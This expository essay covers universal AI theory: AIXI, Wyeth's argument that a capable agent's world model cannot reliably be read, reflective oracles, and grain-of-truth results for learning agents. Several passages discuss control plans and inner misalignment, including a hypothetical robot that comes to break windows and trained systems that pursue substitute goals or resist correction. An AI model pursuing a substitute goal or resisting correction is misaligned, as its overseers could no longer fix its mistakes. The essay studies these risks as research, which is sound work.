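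A joint distribution alone does not keep the robot out of the radioactive rooms, because joint AIXI still plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step. Wyeth therefore prefers an agent that chooses only its current action and predicts its later actions as it would any other event. Such an agent can learn that it misbehaves under radiation, but it may also distrust itself without cause. Suppose it stands on an island and could easily swim to a better one. Reaching the better island is worth 1, staying 0.6 and drowning 0. An agent that trusts its own plan jumps in, but one that sees only a 50% chance that it will swim once in the water values the jump at 0.5, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

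## The case that a rich world model can be used but not read

Suppose AIXI's class contains an accurate model of the world, and experience has given that model nearly all the weight. In 2026 Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises, argued that anyone who can run the model can use its predictions, but nobody has a reliable way to find out what the model is about. If he is right, an engineer who wants the agent to protect people has no reliable way to find the part of the model that stands for people and write a goal in terms of it.

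He starts from AIXI's ontology, which consists of Turing machines that generate a first-person history, meaning the percepts that one agent receives in response to its actions. Only AIXI has a special place in this ontology, because the actions come from it. People, rival agents and thunderstorms are all regularities in the percepts, and a program may reproduce all three without a separate part for any of them. A designer who wants to refer to a human therefore has no symbol for one, and would have to specify the right pattern in terms of programs and percepts.

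### From programs to predictions

AIXI's plans depend only on the mixture's predictions, not on how the weight is spread over the programs behind them. So two agents with the same mixture, the same rewards and the same way of breaking ties make the same choices after every history. In *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory*, a list of short lessons, Wyeth infers that building a strong predictive model is easier than understanding its ontology.

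Two learners can make identical predictions while giving most of their weight to different programs. Suppose two programs, Flip and Count, both print 0101... forever. Flip remembers the last symbol and prints the opposite, while Count keeps a running total of its steps and prints the remainder after dividing by two. One learner gives Flip a weight of 0.8, Count 0.1 and a fair coin 0.1, and a second learner swaps the weights of Flip and Count. Both learners give a probability of 0.95 to a first symbol of 0 and, after seeing it, about 0.974 to a 1. No sequence of symbols will ever make their predictions differ. As with the programs for the blinking lamp, the ratio between the weights of Flip and Count never changes, so it stays at 8 to 1 for the first learner and 1 to 8 for the second. The first learner's weights imply that probably nothing in the world is counting, while the second's imply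 that something probably is.

The universal prior has the same ambiguity. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that every Solomonoff prior is a weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and that every such mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine if a computer can approximate its weights from below. The list of hypotheses may contain the same semimeasure many times, so one can move weight between the copies without changing the mixture. Sterkenburg's *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that feeding universal machines from another computable random source instead of fair coin flips gives exactly the same class of predictors, provided the source gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. The rule that each added bit halves a program's weight is therefore one of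 many ways to describe the predictor.

Differences between AIXI's programs affect its predictions only if some action could reveal them. *Gears vs Behavior* describes two gearboxes that turn a wheel in the same way for every turn of a crank. A program can learn to predict the wheel perfectly without predicting what someone would see on opening the box. But opening the box is an action that produces percepts. Programs that predict different gears therefore predict different percepts, and the mixture takes these differences into account. Flip and Count differ only in ways that no action could ever reveal. The same might be true of two programs that make the same predictions about everything people do but divide the world into different kinds of things.

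### What Rice's theorem rules out

An engineer who can inspect the agent's memory as well as its predictions could see whether Flip or Count has more weight. Wyeth argues that even full access would not make the agent's beliefs reliably readable, because of Rice's theorem. According to the theorem, if a property depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

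The proof shows that a checker for the property could solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints a 1. Take any program *T*, and write a new program that runs *T* without printing its output and then prints a 1. The new program prints a 1 exactly when *T* halts, so the checker would tell us whether *T* halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. Similar proofs work for other properties of behaviour, including whether two programs always make the same predictions. So no algorithm can sort AIXI's hypotheses into groups that make the same predictions, or filter out the programs that stop producing output.

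Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs over unlimited time, which is a weaker result than the word "unreadable" suggests. An engineer needs to read only the few programs that have most of the weight, and some of those may be easy. If a program is sure to produce the next thousand cycles, a question about them can be decided by running it. The theorem also covers only behaviour, whereas whether a program contains a model of a person is partly a question about its internal structure. The obstacle there is that nobody has defined "contains a model of a person" precisely enough for an algorithm to check.

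The theorem shows that no general method can be guaranteed to work. Wyeth also claims that designers shouldn't count on reading the models they will actually build, but this claim rests on his judgement of current research. He thinks present techniques for interpreting neural networks capture only a small part of what goes on inside them and tend to find what is easy to look for.

### What a safety plan can rely on

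Wyeth concludes that plans for controlling a very capable agent should rely on what it could plausibly expose, such as its predictions, its reward signal and the way it plans. He rejects any plan that requires someone to find an object labelled "human values" in an alien ontology. Designers might instead train an agent only on short-term feedback so that it doesn't make long plans, or make it cautious where several predictive models disagree. The Golden Handcuffs agent fits this approach because its designers choose a range of rewards and a set of mentors without inspecting any hypothesis.

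He concedes that even this may assume too much access. AIXI computes its plans explicitly from its predictions, but reinforcement learning usually trains a network to act, and any planning the network does happens inside its weights. When a language model has first been trained on text, its predictions can be inspected, but later training with rewards makes it harder to separate the model's predictions from its goals.

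Other research programmes assume different kinds of access. In an assistance game, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to infer from their behaviour. The definition of the game names the person and the machine as its two players, so the machine never has to find the person in a world model. Wyeth thinks this is reasonable if the "person" is a designated terminal where instructions arrive. But then someone has to say what it means to satisfy the preferences of a terminal, a physical object that other things in the world can tamper with. He considers this the main open problem for assistance games and thinks their usual notation hides it.

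Singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a network's possible settings affects what it learns, assumes much finer access to the network's internals. Its researchers examine a network's microscopic structure throughout training and hope to control how it generalises, mostly by choosing its data. Wyeth worries that this approach is too focused on detail, because even a complete account of how data shape a network wouldn't tell designers which generalisation they want. They might also have to get the generalisation right the first time, since an agent that resists correction could stop them from fixing a mistake.

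Natural latents are summary variables that very different learners might all come to use. Research on them starts by assuming little access to a model and tries to gain more by making the model's ontology visible. Wyeth thinks this is a good strategy but expects progress to be hard. If this research succeeded, designers could do some of the things he now advises them not to count on.

### Five lessons and the theorems behind them

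Wyeth warns that many of the lessons in *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory* are perspectives that the mathematics suggests, not translations of theorems. Five of the lessons concern the difference between predicting well and understanding, and some follow from their theorems much more closely than others.

**Many good explanations imply a better combined one.** The theorem is Leonid Levin's coding theorem. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a random program prints the finite string *x* and halts. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* states the result as

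$$-\log_2 m(x) \;\le\; K(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 m(x) + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on *x*. A string that many programs print must therefore also have a short program. According to *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026), the key fact is that if *k* programs of *n* bits print *x*, then some program of about $n - \log_2 k$ bits prints it too, give or take a constant. If 1,024 programs of 100 bits print *x*, there is one of about 90 bits.

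*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) proves a slightly weaker version by counting. There are at most $2^{101}$ programs of up to 100 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so at most $2^{91}$ strings can be printed by 1,024 or more of them. A computer can list these strings by running all the programs in parallel and adding a string when the 1,024th program that prints it finishes. Specifying *x* then takes at most 91 bits for its position in the list, plus a few bits for the numbers 100 and 1,024.

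The lesson follows from the theorem for programs that print the same finite string. For explanations that only roughly agree, as most explanations of real events do, the theorem only suggests it. The new program is an instruction to carry out an enormous search and stop at a certain point. It doesn't synthesize the old programs as a better scientific theory might, and a reader would learn less from it than from any of the 1,024 originals.

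**Prediction is close to compression but not identical to it.** Let $Km(x)$ be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with *x*, which is the best compression of *x* by a single program. Let $KM(x)$ be $-\log_2$ of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to *x*, which is the mixture's total loss on *x*. The two differ by at most about $2\log_2 Km(x)$ bits. Péter Gács proved in 1983 that no constant bounds this difference for all *x*, which refuted a conjecture by Levin.

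Hutter (2003), in *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, studied a learner that predicts from the shortest program alone, using $2^{-Km}$ in place of the mixture's probability. If a program generates the sequence without randomness, the number of times the learner gives the correct next symbol a probability below 1 is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. On random sequences, its forecasts may never converge to the true probabilities. Program lengths are whole numbers, so every forecast has to be 1, 1/2, 1/4 or some smaller power of one half. If a coin lands 1 with probability 3/8, the nearest possible forecasts are 1/4 and 1/2, so the learner will always be wrong by at least 1/8, however much data it gets. Rescaling the two forecasts to add up to one fixes this for some coins but causes the same problem for others, such as one with a probability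 of 5/12.

This lesson does follow, though Hutter's coin supports it more directly than Gács's theorem does. On typical sequences from such a coin, the shortest program's length stays within a constant of the mixture's loss, but the forecasts still go wrong. This also matters for anyone who hopes to read AIXI's beliefs from its single best hypothesis, because that hypothesis may not predict what AIXI predicts.

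**More computation should reduce surprise.** Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a computer's estimate of the mixture's probability for a history never falls as the computer runs more programs for longer. Surprise at the history, measured by log loss, therefore never rises.

But surprise at the next symbol can rise. Suppose a learner has found only one program that prints its history *x*, a 10-bit program that predicts a 1 next. After more computing, the learner finds an 8-bit program that also prints *x* but predicts a 0. The second program has four times the weight of the first, so the learner's probability for a 1 falls from 1 to 1/5.

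| | Before more computing | After more computing |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at *x* | 10 bits | 7.7 bits |
| Further surprise if a 1 comes | 0 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Surprise at *x* followed by 1 | 10 bits | 10 bits |

The extra computation raised the estimated probability of the past but lowered the predicted probability of the 1. This problem has no general fix, because no program can approximate the mixture's predictions from below. More computation never lowers the estimated probability of a whole history, including the latest symbol once it has arrived, but it can lower the predicted probability of the symbol that comes next.

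**Knowledge can look like noise to someone who lacks the code for it.** Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, considers a race between eight horses that win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. The best code represents a win by the favourite as 0, a win by the second horse as 10, and so on up to six binary digits for each of the four outsiders. It uses two digits per race on average, where a plain list of winners would need three. With these probabilities, the coded record of many races has exactly the statistics of fair coin flips, so it looks like noise to anyone without the code book, even though every winner can be recovered with it.

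Wyeth's example is Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a random program halts. Its first *n* binary digits are enough to determine which programs of up to *n* bits halt. To do this, one runs all programs in parallel, adds up the weights of those that have stopped, and waits until the total reaches the value of those *n* digits. Any program of up to *n* bits that is still running will never stop, because its weight would push the total above Ω. Yet no program much shorter than *n* bits can print these digits, and they pass every computable test of randomness.

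These examples prove that highly compressed knowledge can look like noise, but not that knowledge usually does. Most noise contains no knowledge. A comment on Wyeth's list adds that an outsider who keeps studying an unfamiliar body of knowledge will start to understand pieces of it, as we would expect from the lesson about longer thought.

In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Wyeth uses the idea to argue that a learner with short, elegant code would not stay readable. One comment on it asks whether the source code of such a system would contain the fact that tyres are usually black. If it did, the code would be as complicated as the world. If it did not, the system would have to learn the fact and store it outside the elegant code. Wyeth also cites Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn complex sequences must be complex. He concludes that simple code does not by itself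 make a system safe. But something complex can still be readable, as a long encyclopedia is. Another comment suggests building learners from combinations of small programs with visible structure, but grants that simple, transparent structures can still behave unpredictably.

**One cannot know that further thought is unnecessary.** The theorem here concerns the probability that goes missing when programs fall silent. Wood and colleagues proved that for Solomonoff's mixture *M* and every string *x* of zeros and ones,

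$$\frac{M(x) - M(x0) - M(x1)}{M(x)} \;\ge\; c \cdot 2^{-K(\ell(x))}$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the length of *x* and *c* is a positive constant. The proof takes any program that prints *x* and perhaps more, and wraps it in an instruction to stop after $\ell(x)$ symbols. The wrapper costs a fixed number of bits plus the bits needed to state the length. If that comes to 30 bits, then at least one part in $2^{30}$, or about a billion, of the mixture's weight is on programs that print exactly *x* and then nothing.

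The lesson doesn't follow from missing probability alone. Suppose a learner knew that its probabilities for 0 and 1 added up to one. If it had computed lower bounds of 0.69 and 0.30, it would know both probabilities to within 0.01 and could stop. With missing probability this check fails, because the last 0.01 might belong to 0, to 1 or to there being no next bit. A learner that could calculate the missing share could subtract it and still use the check, so the lesson also depends on the fact that no program can compute that share, which Wyeth mentions in a comment on his list. Together, the two facts establish the lesson for the universal mixture, but not for a learner with three hypotheses, which can finish its calculation and know that it has finished.

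Wyeth's name for this lesson, "Grain of Ignorance", reflects a view of the missing probability that he develops with Hutter. Theorists have often treated the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument that it tends to match any real chance of death, and they think it equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. On the second reading, the mixture represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

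### Does the framework hide failures of learned goals?

Wyeth's advice relies on the reward signal, and a reader who shares his enthusiasm for AIXI objected that the framework leaves out a problem with this. AIXI's goal is part of its definition, so it cannot end up with a different one. A trained system has whatever goals its training produces, and it may pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training. Researchers call this inner misalignment. If this is a serious danger, a theory that assumes it away could make a plan look much safer than it is.

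Michael Cohen, who led the work on Mentee and other agents that learn from mentors, replied that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment within the AIXI framework. He doubts it is a likely problem for highly advanced agents but considers it fully compatible with the theory.

Wyeth's answer explains how something like it could arise. AIXI receives rewards as part of its percepts, so it has to learn what produces them, and a bad prior can make it believe a bizarre explanation. For example, a robot might receive a reward each evening if the floor is clean. One hypothesis is that this will continue, and another is that from 1 January the reward will be for broken windows instead. Both fit everything that happens before that date. If the second has too much prior weight, the robot will clean all year and then start breaking windows, and an onlooker would say that it had learned the wrong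 goal.

The resemblance is limited. AIXI drops the second hypothesis and goes back to cleaning when no reward comes on the evening of 1 January, but a trained robot that had come to value broken windows for their own sake would have no reason to stop. A false belief about rewards does comparable damage only if acting on it leads into a trap or if, as with a dogmatic prior, holding it makes the agent avoid testing it.

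Wyeth accepts that trained systems might not pursue reward, and describes several ways this could happen. A system might lose its connection to reward when training ends, stop caring about reward after reflecting on what it is, or turn out to have been pursuing a close substitute that some change in the world then separates from reward. Discussions with Cohen made him less worried about the last two. Developers reward these systems across a very wide range of tasks, and the systems are useful only because they generalise well. He asks why a change of date that could suddenly alter a system's goals would not also ruin its abilities.

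One answer is that experience corrects a system's abilities more reliably than its goals. A system that misjudges how windows break will fail at whatever it is trying to do, so almost any task trains it to judge correctly. A system with a substitute goal that has always coincided with reward makes no error that training could detect, and it can keep all its skills when the goal and reward no longer coincide. Good generalisation in prediction is therefore only weak evidence that a system will keep pursuing reward. Wyeth says that he remains confused about the question and isn't convinced there is a problem, though he doesn't think anyone should proceed as if there were none. He lists approximate alignment to an explicit reward signal among the engineering advances that safety researchers may reasonably hope for, so the part of his advice that relies on rewards depends on an advance nobody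 has yet made.

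## Whether a hypothesis class can contain the learner

AIXI has no accurate model of a world it shares with a second AIXI. Every hypothesis in its class is a program, and no program can reproduce AIXI's choices, so the class does not contain a world shaped by those choices. The learning problem is therefore not realizable, and the two agents are not guaranteed to ever learn to predict each other. The argument over whether anyone could read AIXI's models assumed that at least one of them was accurate, and that assumption fails here.

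### Why a bigger class does not help

Letting every hypothesis consult a halting oracle adds the missing hypotheses, but the enlarged class still doesn't contain its own learner. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts. Programs with this device can calculate the predictions of Solomonoff's mixture to any precision, so a world that contains an ordinary Solomonoff predictor is now in the class. However, the learner now has to average over the enlarged class, and no program can calculate the new average's predictions, even with the halting oracle. The same problem arises one level higher with a stronger device that also answers questions about programs that use the halting oracle. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that this happens with every oracle that gives fixed answers.

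The reason is again Putnam's argument. A program that can calculate the predictor's forecasts can also print whichever symbol they assign the lower probability, and extra computing power helps this program as much as it helps the predictor.

### Players who learn about each other

Game theorists ran into the same obstacle. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing strategy while the others kept theirs, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, learn from one another's moves, and always choose the best response to their beliefs. They proved that if each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. They called this condition on the priors a "grain of truth".

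The condition is hard to meet because the players are Bayesians. Their strategies are best responses to a prior over some class, so that class must contain the best responses to priors over it.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains its own best responses. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round and then defects forever, or starts defecting earlier if the opponent does. A player who expects the opponent to defect from round 10 does best to defect from round 9, and that strategy is also in the class. The class loses this property if it also includes "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then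 copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected might then want to offer cooperation again, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat, but no strategy in the class would make that offer.

A class that holds only the strategies of one equilibrium is useless because it leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is also useless because it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight. For classes between these extremes, John Nachbar, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved several impossibility results. The first nontrivial class that works came 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, according to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

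### An oracle that may answer at random

The solution came from the reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). They wanted a game theory in which players are "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds", so that an agent could model other agents as ordinary parts of its environment. If two agents are programs that each predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. With a reflective oracle, a program can query the oracle for what another program would print instead of running it, even if that other program uses the same oracle.

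A query consists of a program *T*, which may flip coins and consult the oracle *O*, an input *x*, and a threshold *p*. It asks whether *T* prints 1 on input *x* with probability greater than *p*. Let $\lambda(1 \mid x)$ and $\lambda(0 \mid x)$ be the probabilities that *T* prints 1 and 0 when it uses *O*. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

$$\begin{aligned}
\lambda(1 \mid x) > p \;&\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers } 1 \\
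\lambda(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;&\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers } 0
\end{aligned}$$

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or choose one at random.

A "liar" program asks the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, and then does the opposite, printing 0 if the oracle answers 1 and 1 if the oracle answers 0. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers 1. If *q* were above one half, the liar would print 0 more often than 1, so the oracle would always have to answer 0, which would make *q* equal to 0. If *q* were below one half, the liar would print 1 more often than 0, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, which would make *q* equal to 1. The only consistent value is therefore one half. The liar then prints each symbol with probability one half, so neither answer is forced and the oracle can answer at random.

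The oracle's randomness always makes the liar's probability of printing 1 equal to the threshold. If the liar asks about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, so the liar prints 1 with probability 0.3.

A program that obeys the oracle's answer has the opposite problem, because more than one answer can be correct. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and run the same program, which keeps to whichever side the other driver is more likely to choose. An oracle that always answers "left" and one that always answers "right" both satisfy the two conditions for a reflective oracle. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and choosing one amounts to choosing a convention. If the drivers consulted different oracles, each could be certain of the other's choice but wrong, and they could crash.

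The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues found a procedure that constructs one in the limit. It lists all queries, and at stage *k* it assigns answer probabilities to the first *k* of them, in multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs the programs in those queries for *k* steps to check for violations. If it can't extend an assignment consistently to the next stage, it goes back and tries another. Each stage has only finitely many assignments, so the procedure returns to any stage only finitely often, and every answer eventually settles.

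This also shows that a reflective oracle cannot replace a halting oracle. If it could, a liar could calculate the probability of the oracle's answer without asking for it, and then contradict the oracle with certainty.

### A class that contains its own best predictor

A reflective oracle also assigns the probability left over when a program may stop producing output. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever without printing anything. If asked whether the probability of a 1 exceeds *p*, the oracle must answer 1 for every *p* below 0.5 and 0 for every *p* above 0.7. Wyeth and colleagues also require its answers to switch at a single point in between. If the switch is at 0.6, we can treat 0.6 as the program's probability of printing 1 and 0.4 as its probability of printing 0. A program can find the switch by repeatedly halving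 the interval that contains it, and ten queries locate it to within 1/1,024.

The oracle thus completes every semimeasure into a probability measure. The reflective class is the set of all programs completed by one fixed oracle, and it contains every computable measure.

It also contains a mixture that dominates the whole class. For Solomonoff's mixture this was impossible in the strict sense, because its predictions are ratios that no program can approximate from below. Here, the predictor is a program that knows its own code. To predict the symbol *a* after the string *x*, it asks the oracle for its own completed probability for *x*, written $\xi(x)$, and approximates

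$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}\,\nu(a \mid x)$$

from below. The oracle supplies the denominator to any precision, so only the sum is still rising. There is no vicious circle, because *x* is shorter than the string whose probability the program is calculating. The oracle then assigns any probability still missing, which can only raise $\xi(a \mid x)$ above this sum. Multiplying by $\xi(x)$ gives dominance:

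$$\xi(xa) \;\ge\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(xa)$$

Putnam's contrarian is now harmless. Suppose it asks the oracle whether the mixture's probability for a 1 is greater than one half, and prints 0 on a yes and 1 on a no. The contrarian is in the class, so the mixture's expected excess loss on its output is finite. If the contrarian's prior weight is $2^{-50}$, that loss is at most 50 bits. Whenever the mixture gives one symbol a higher probability, the contrarian prints the other with certainty, and the mixture loses more than one bit. The expected number of such steps is therefore below 50. At every other step the mixture's probability is exactly one half, and the oracle's random answer determines what the contrarian prints.

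Acting requires one more step, because the agent has to compare the values of its actions. Suppose there are two actions, α and β, with values between 0 and 1. A program can print 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big)$$

and the agent can ask the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes α. Ties are what put AIXI itself beyond limit-computability. Here a tie gives exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is as good as the other.

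A Bayesian agent's best policy for the reflective class is therefore computable with the oracle, and a world containing other such agents is also in the class. Leike concludes in his thesis that each agent has a grain of truth even if its environment contains "other Bayesian agents of equal power". But the actions of Leike's agent are still inputs from outside its world. A hypothesis may contain a perfect copy of the agent without specifying that the copy is the agent, so this construction doesn't solve the anvil problem.

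### What happens when such agents play

In the simplest case, every agent already knows the others' policies. Each policy must then be the best response to policies that depend on it. Leike and colleagues proved that the oracle always makes a consistent solution available, and that this solution is a Nash equilibrium even after moves that no agent would actually make. In a single round of matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Each player's two options are then equally good, and the oracle breaks the tie by choosing each with probability one half.

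Wyeth and colleagues proved Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion for Bayesian players who start out ignorant and model each opponent with the mixture over the reflective class. With probability one, play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players must know the rules and their own payoffs, see all the moves, and treat their opponents' choices as independent, but they need not know the opponents' payoffs or assume that the opponents are rational. The 2016 paper had claimed this result on the condition that all the players know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, found that its statement and proof were not quite correct and that the extra condition is unnecessary.

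However, all the players must share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say the result shows that equilibria arise naturally to the extent that it is natural to give everyone the same oracle. This assumes a lot because, as the case of the two drivers shows, players who share an oracle have already agreed on how to resolve every situation in which each one's best choice depends on the other's. Kalai and Lehrer's players were supposed to reach agreement by learning, but players who share an oracle start with part of that agreement.

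If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough for them to learn to play well. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads, so the agent that wins on a match wins two rounds in three. Either agent could win every round by changing its policy, but each has a dogmatic prior under which any departure from its routine probably leads to zero reward forever, so neither ever changes. A grain of truth lets the agents predict what will happen under their current policies, but it doesn't give them a reason to explore others.

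Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time, does better. If all the agents use it over the reflective class, then in any computable game the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of the best response tends to 1. These policies are limit-computable. The guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, since agents that have ruined one another still count as playing an equilibrium if none of them can now do anything that would help. Agents may also respond badly in situations that never come up.

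### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can also have trouble predicting its own behaviour. AIXI plans a whole sequence of best actions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead predicts its own future actions using a mixture over policies, which it keeps alongside its mixture over environments. It then estimates the value of each available action by assuming that it will behave as predicted afterwards. For these predictions to be reliable, the agent's actual policy should be in the mixture over policies, but that policy depends on the whole mixture.

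This is the grain-of-truth problem with a single player. Catt and colleagues had left open how to solve it, and Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Their result doesn't cover how several agents would play. An agent with consistent beliefs can also still distrust itself needlessly, as the agent that never left its island did.

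In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues extend self-prediction to many agents. Each hypothesis describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent, and it predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts, as in joint AIXI. Reflective oracles ensure that the class of universes satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

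This can change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent plays a single round with the payoffs above against a program much like itself, and believes that the two will make the same choice with probability *r*, whichever choice it makes. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $3r$, and defecting has one of

$$r \cdot 1 + (1-r)\cdot 4 = 4 - 3r$$

The agent therefore cooperates if *r* is above 2/3. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will always defect, because defecting yields 1 more whatever the other does. The players in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also treat each other's choices as independent of their own, which is why they end up near Nash equilibria.

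Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior by itself leads to such correlated beliefs. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, because the description specifies the program only once. They prove that under their universal prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

They also prove that if the grain-of-truth condition holds, these agents converge to an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is within ε of the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. These beliefs can still be wrong. An agent that always defects learns what others do when it defects, but gets no direct evidence about what they would have done if it had cooperated, so it may go on underestimating its similarity to them.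 Meulemans and colleagues define a stronger "embedded equilibrium" based on the true similarities, but their convergence theorem covers only the subjective kind. Such agents can cooperate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Learning a rule that covers only part of the world

The reflective class still leaves out many worlds. If part of the world follows no rule that a program with the oracle could express, no hypothesis in the class is true. Ideally, the learner would still learn whatever rules do hold.

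Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane tested this in 2011 with sequences like 00 11 11 00, in which every even bit repeats the one before and the odd bits can be anything. They used the predictions of Solomonoff's mixture to choose the odd bits, and found a sequence on which the mixture never fully learns the rule, because at infinitely many even positions its probability for the correct bit is below some fixed number less than 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, point out that the example depends on the mixture's missing probability, much as joint AIXI's failure did when rewards copied actions. They think the failure occurs for some universal mixtures but not all.

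The usual convergence proof fails here for the same reason as it does for joint AIXI. Dominance limits only the total loss over all the bits, so the mixture may lose on the even bits whatever it gains on slightly predictable odd bits.

Kusum closes this loophole with a hypothesis that makes no claim of its own about the odd bits. At odd positions it copies the mixture's own forecast, and at even positions it predicts a repeat with certainty. On the odd bits, the mixture and the hypothesis now lose exactly the same amount, whatever the bits are, so these losses cancel. What remains is

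$$\sum_{t \text{ even}} \log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})} \;\le\; K + C$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program for the rule and *C* is a constant. If $K + C$ is 60, the mixture can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at no more than 60 even positions, even if an adversary picks all the odd bits.

This hypothesis is available only because the reflective class contains its own predictor. A program with the oracle can look up the mixture's forecasts and use them at any point, and the result is still in the class. Without the oracle, no program can reliably supply those forecasts.

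Kusum's theorem also covers rules that give only a range of probabilities. Suppose a rule says that the chance of rain on a Sunday lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and says nothing about other days. The corresponding hypothesis accepts the mixture's forecast if it is within the range and otherwise moves it to the nearer end, so a Sunday forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.3 stays as it is. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the mixture's forecast at step *t* and the permitted range. If the true probabilities obey the rule, then

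$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \;\le\; (K + C)\ln 2$$

where *K* is now the length of the shortest program for both ends of the range. With $K + C = 100$, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. The rest of the process may be entirely incomputable.

A rule of this kind is a partial hypothesis like those in Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. She proved in 2017 that a specially constructed forecaster can learn such incomplete models, including a more general kind than Kusum's ranges. Kusum shows that the reflective version of Solomonoff induction learns such rules without special construction, and bounds its errors by the length of the rule. This result covers only prediction, so it does not establish how an agent should act when its rules leave something unspecified.

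The same device also keeps the mixture's forecasts calibrated on average. Suppose that, among the days on which the mixture gives about a 70% chance of rain, it keeps raining more often than that. A hypothesis that copies the mixture but raises those forecasts slightly would outperform it by more and more bits, which dominance rules out. Kusum proves that, for every sequence, the errors in any such range of forecasts therefore average to zero in the long run, as long as the mixture keeps making forecasts well inside the range.

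### How much ordinary induction can recover

The repeated-bits failure can also be fixed without reflective oracles. Lattimore and colleagues also argued that Solomonoff's mixture learns every deterministic computable rule of this kind once its predictions are rescaled to add up to one. But their proof relied on a result cited as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of that result, and they give a new analysis with explicit bounds. In the table, an error is the probability that the predictor gives to the wrong bit (or fails to give to the right one), *k* is the length of the rule's program, and the totals cover only the bits that the rule determines. I derived the last row from Kusum's bound on log loss, using $1-a \le \ln(1/a)$.

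| Predictor | Kind of rule | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's mixture, not rescaled | Repeated bits | May never go to zero |
| Solomonoff's mixture, rescaled | Any computable rule | Squares add up to at most the order of $k^4 \cdot 4^k$ |
| Solomonoff's mixture, rescaled | Classifier with a time limit | Squares add up to at most the order of $k^3 \log^4 k$ |
| Mixture that takes the inputs as given | Classifier | Add up to at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant |
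| Kusum's reflective mixture | Any computable rule | Add up to at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant |

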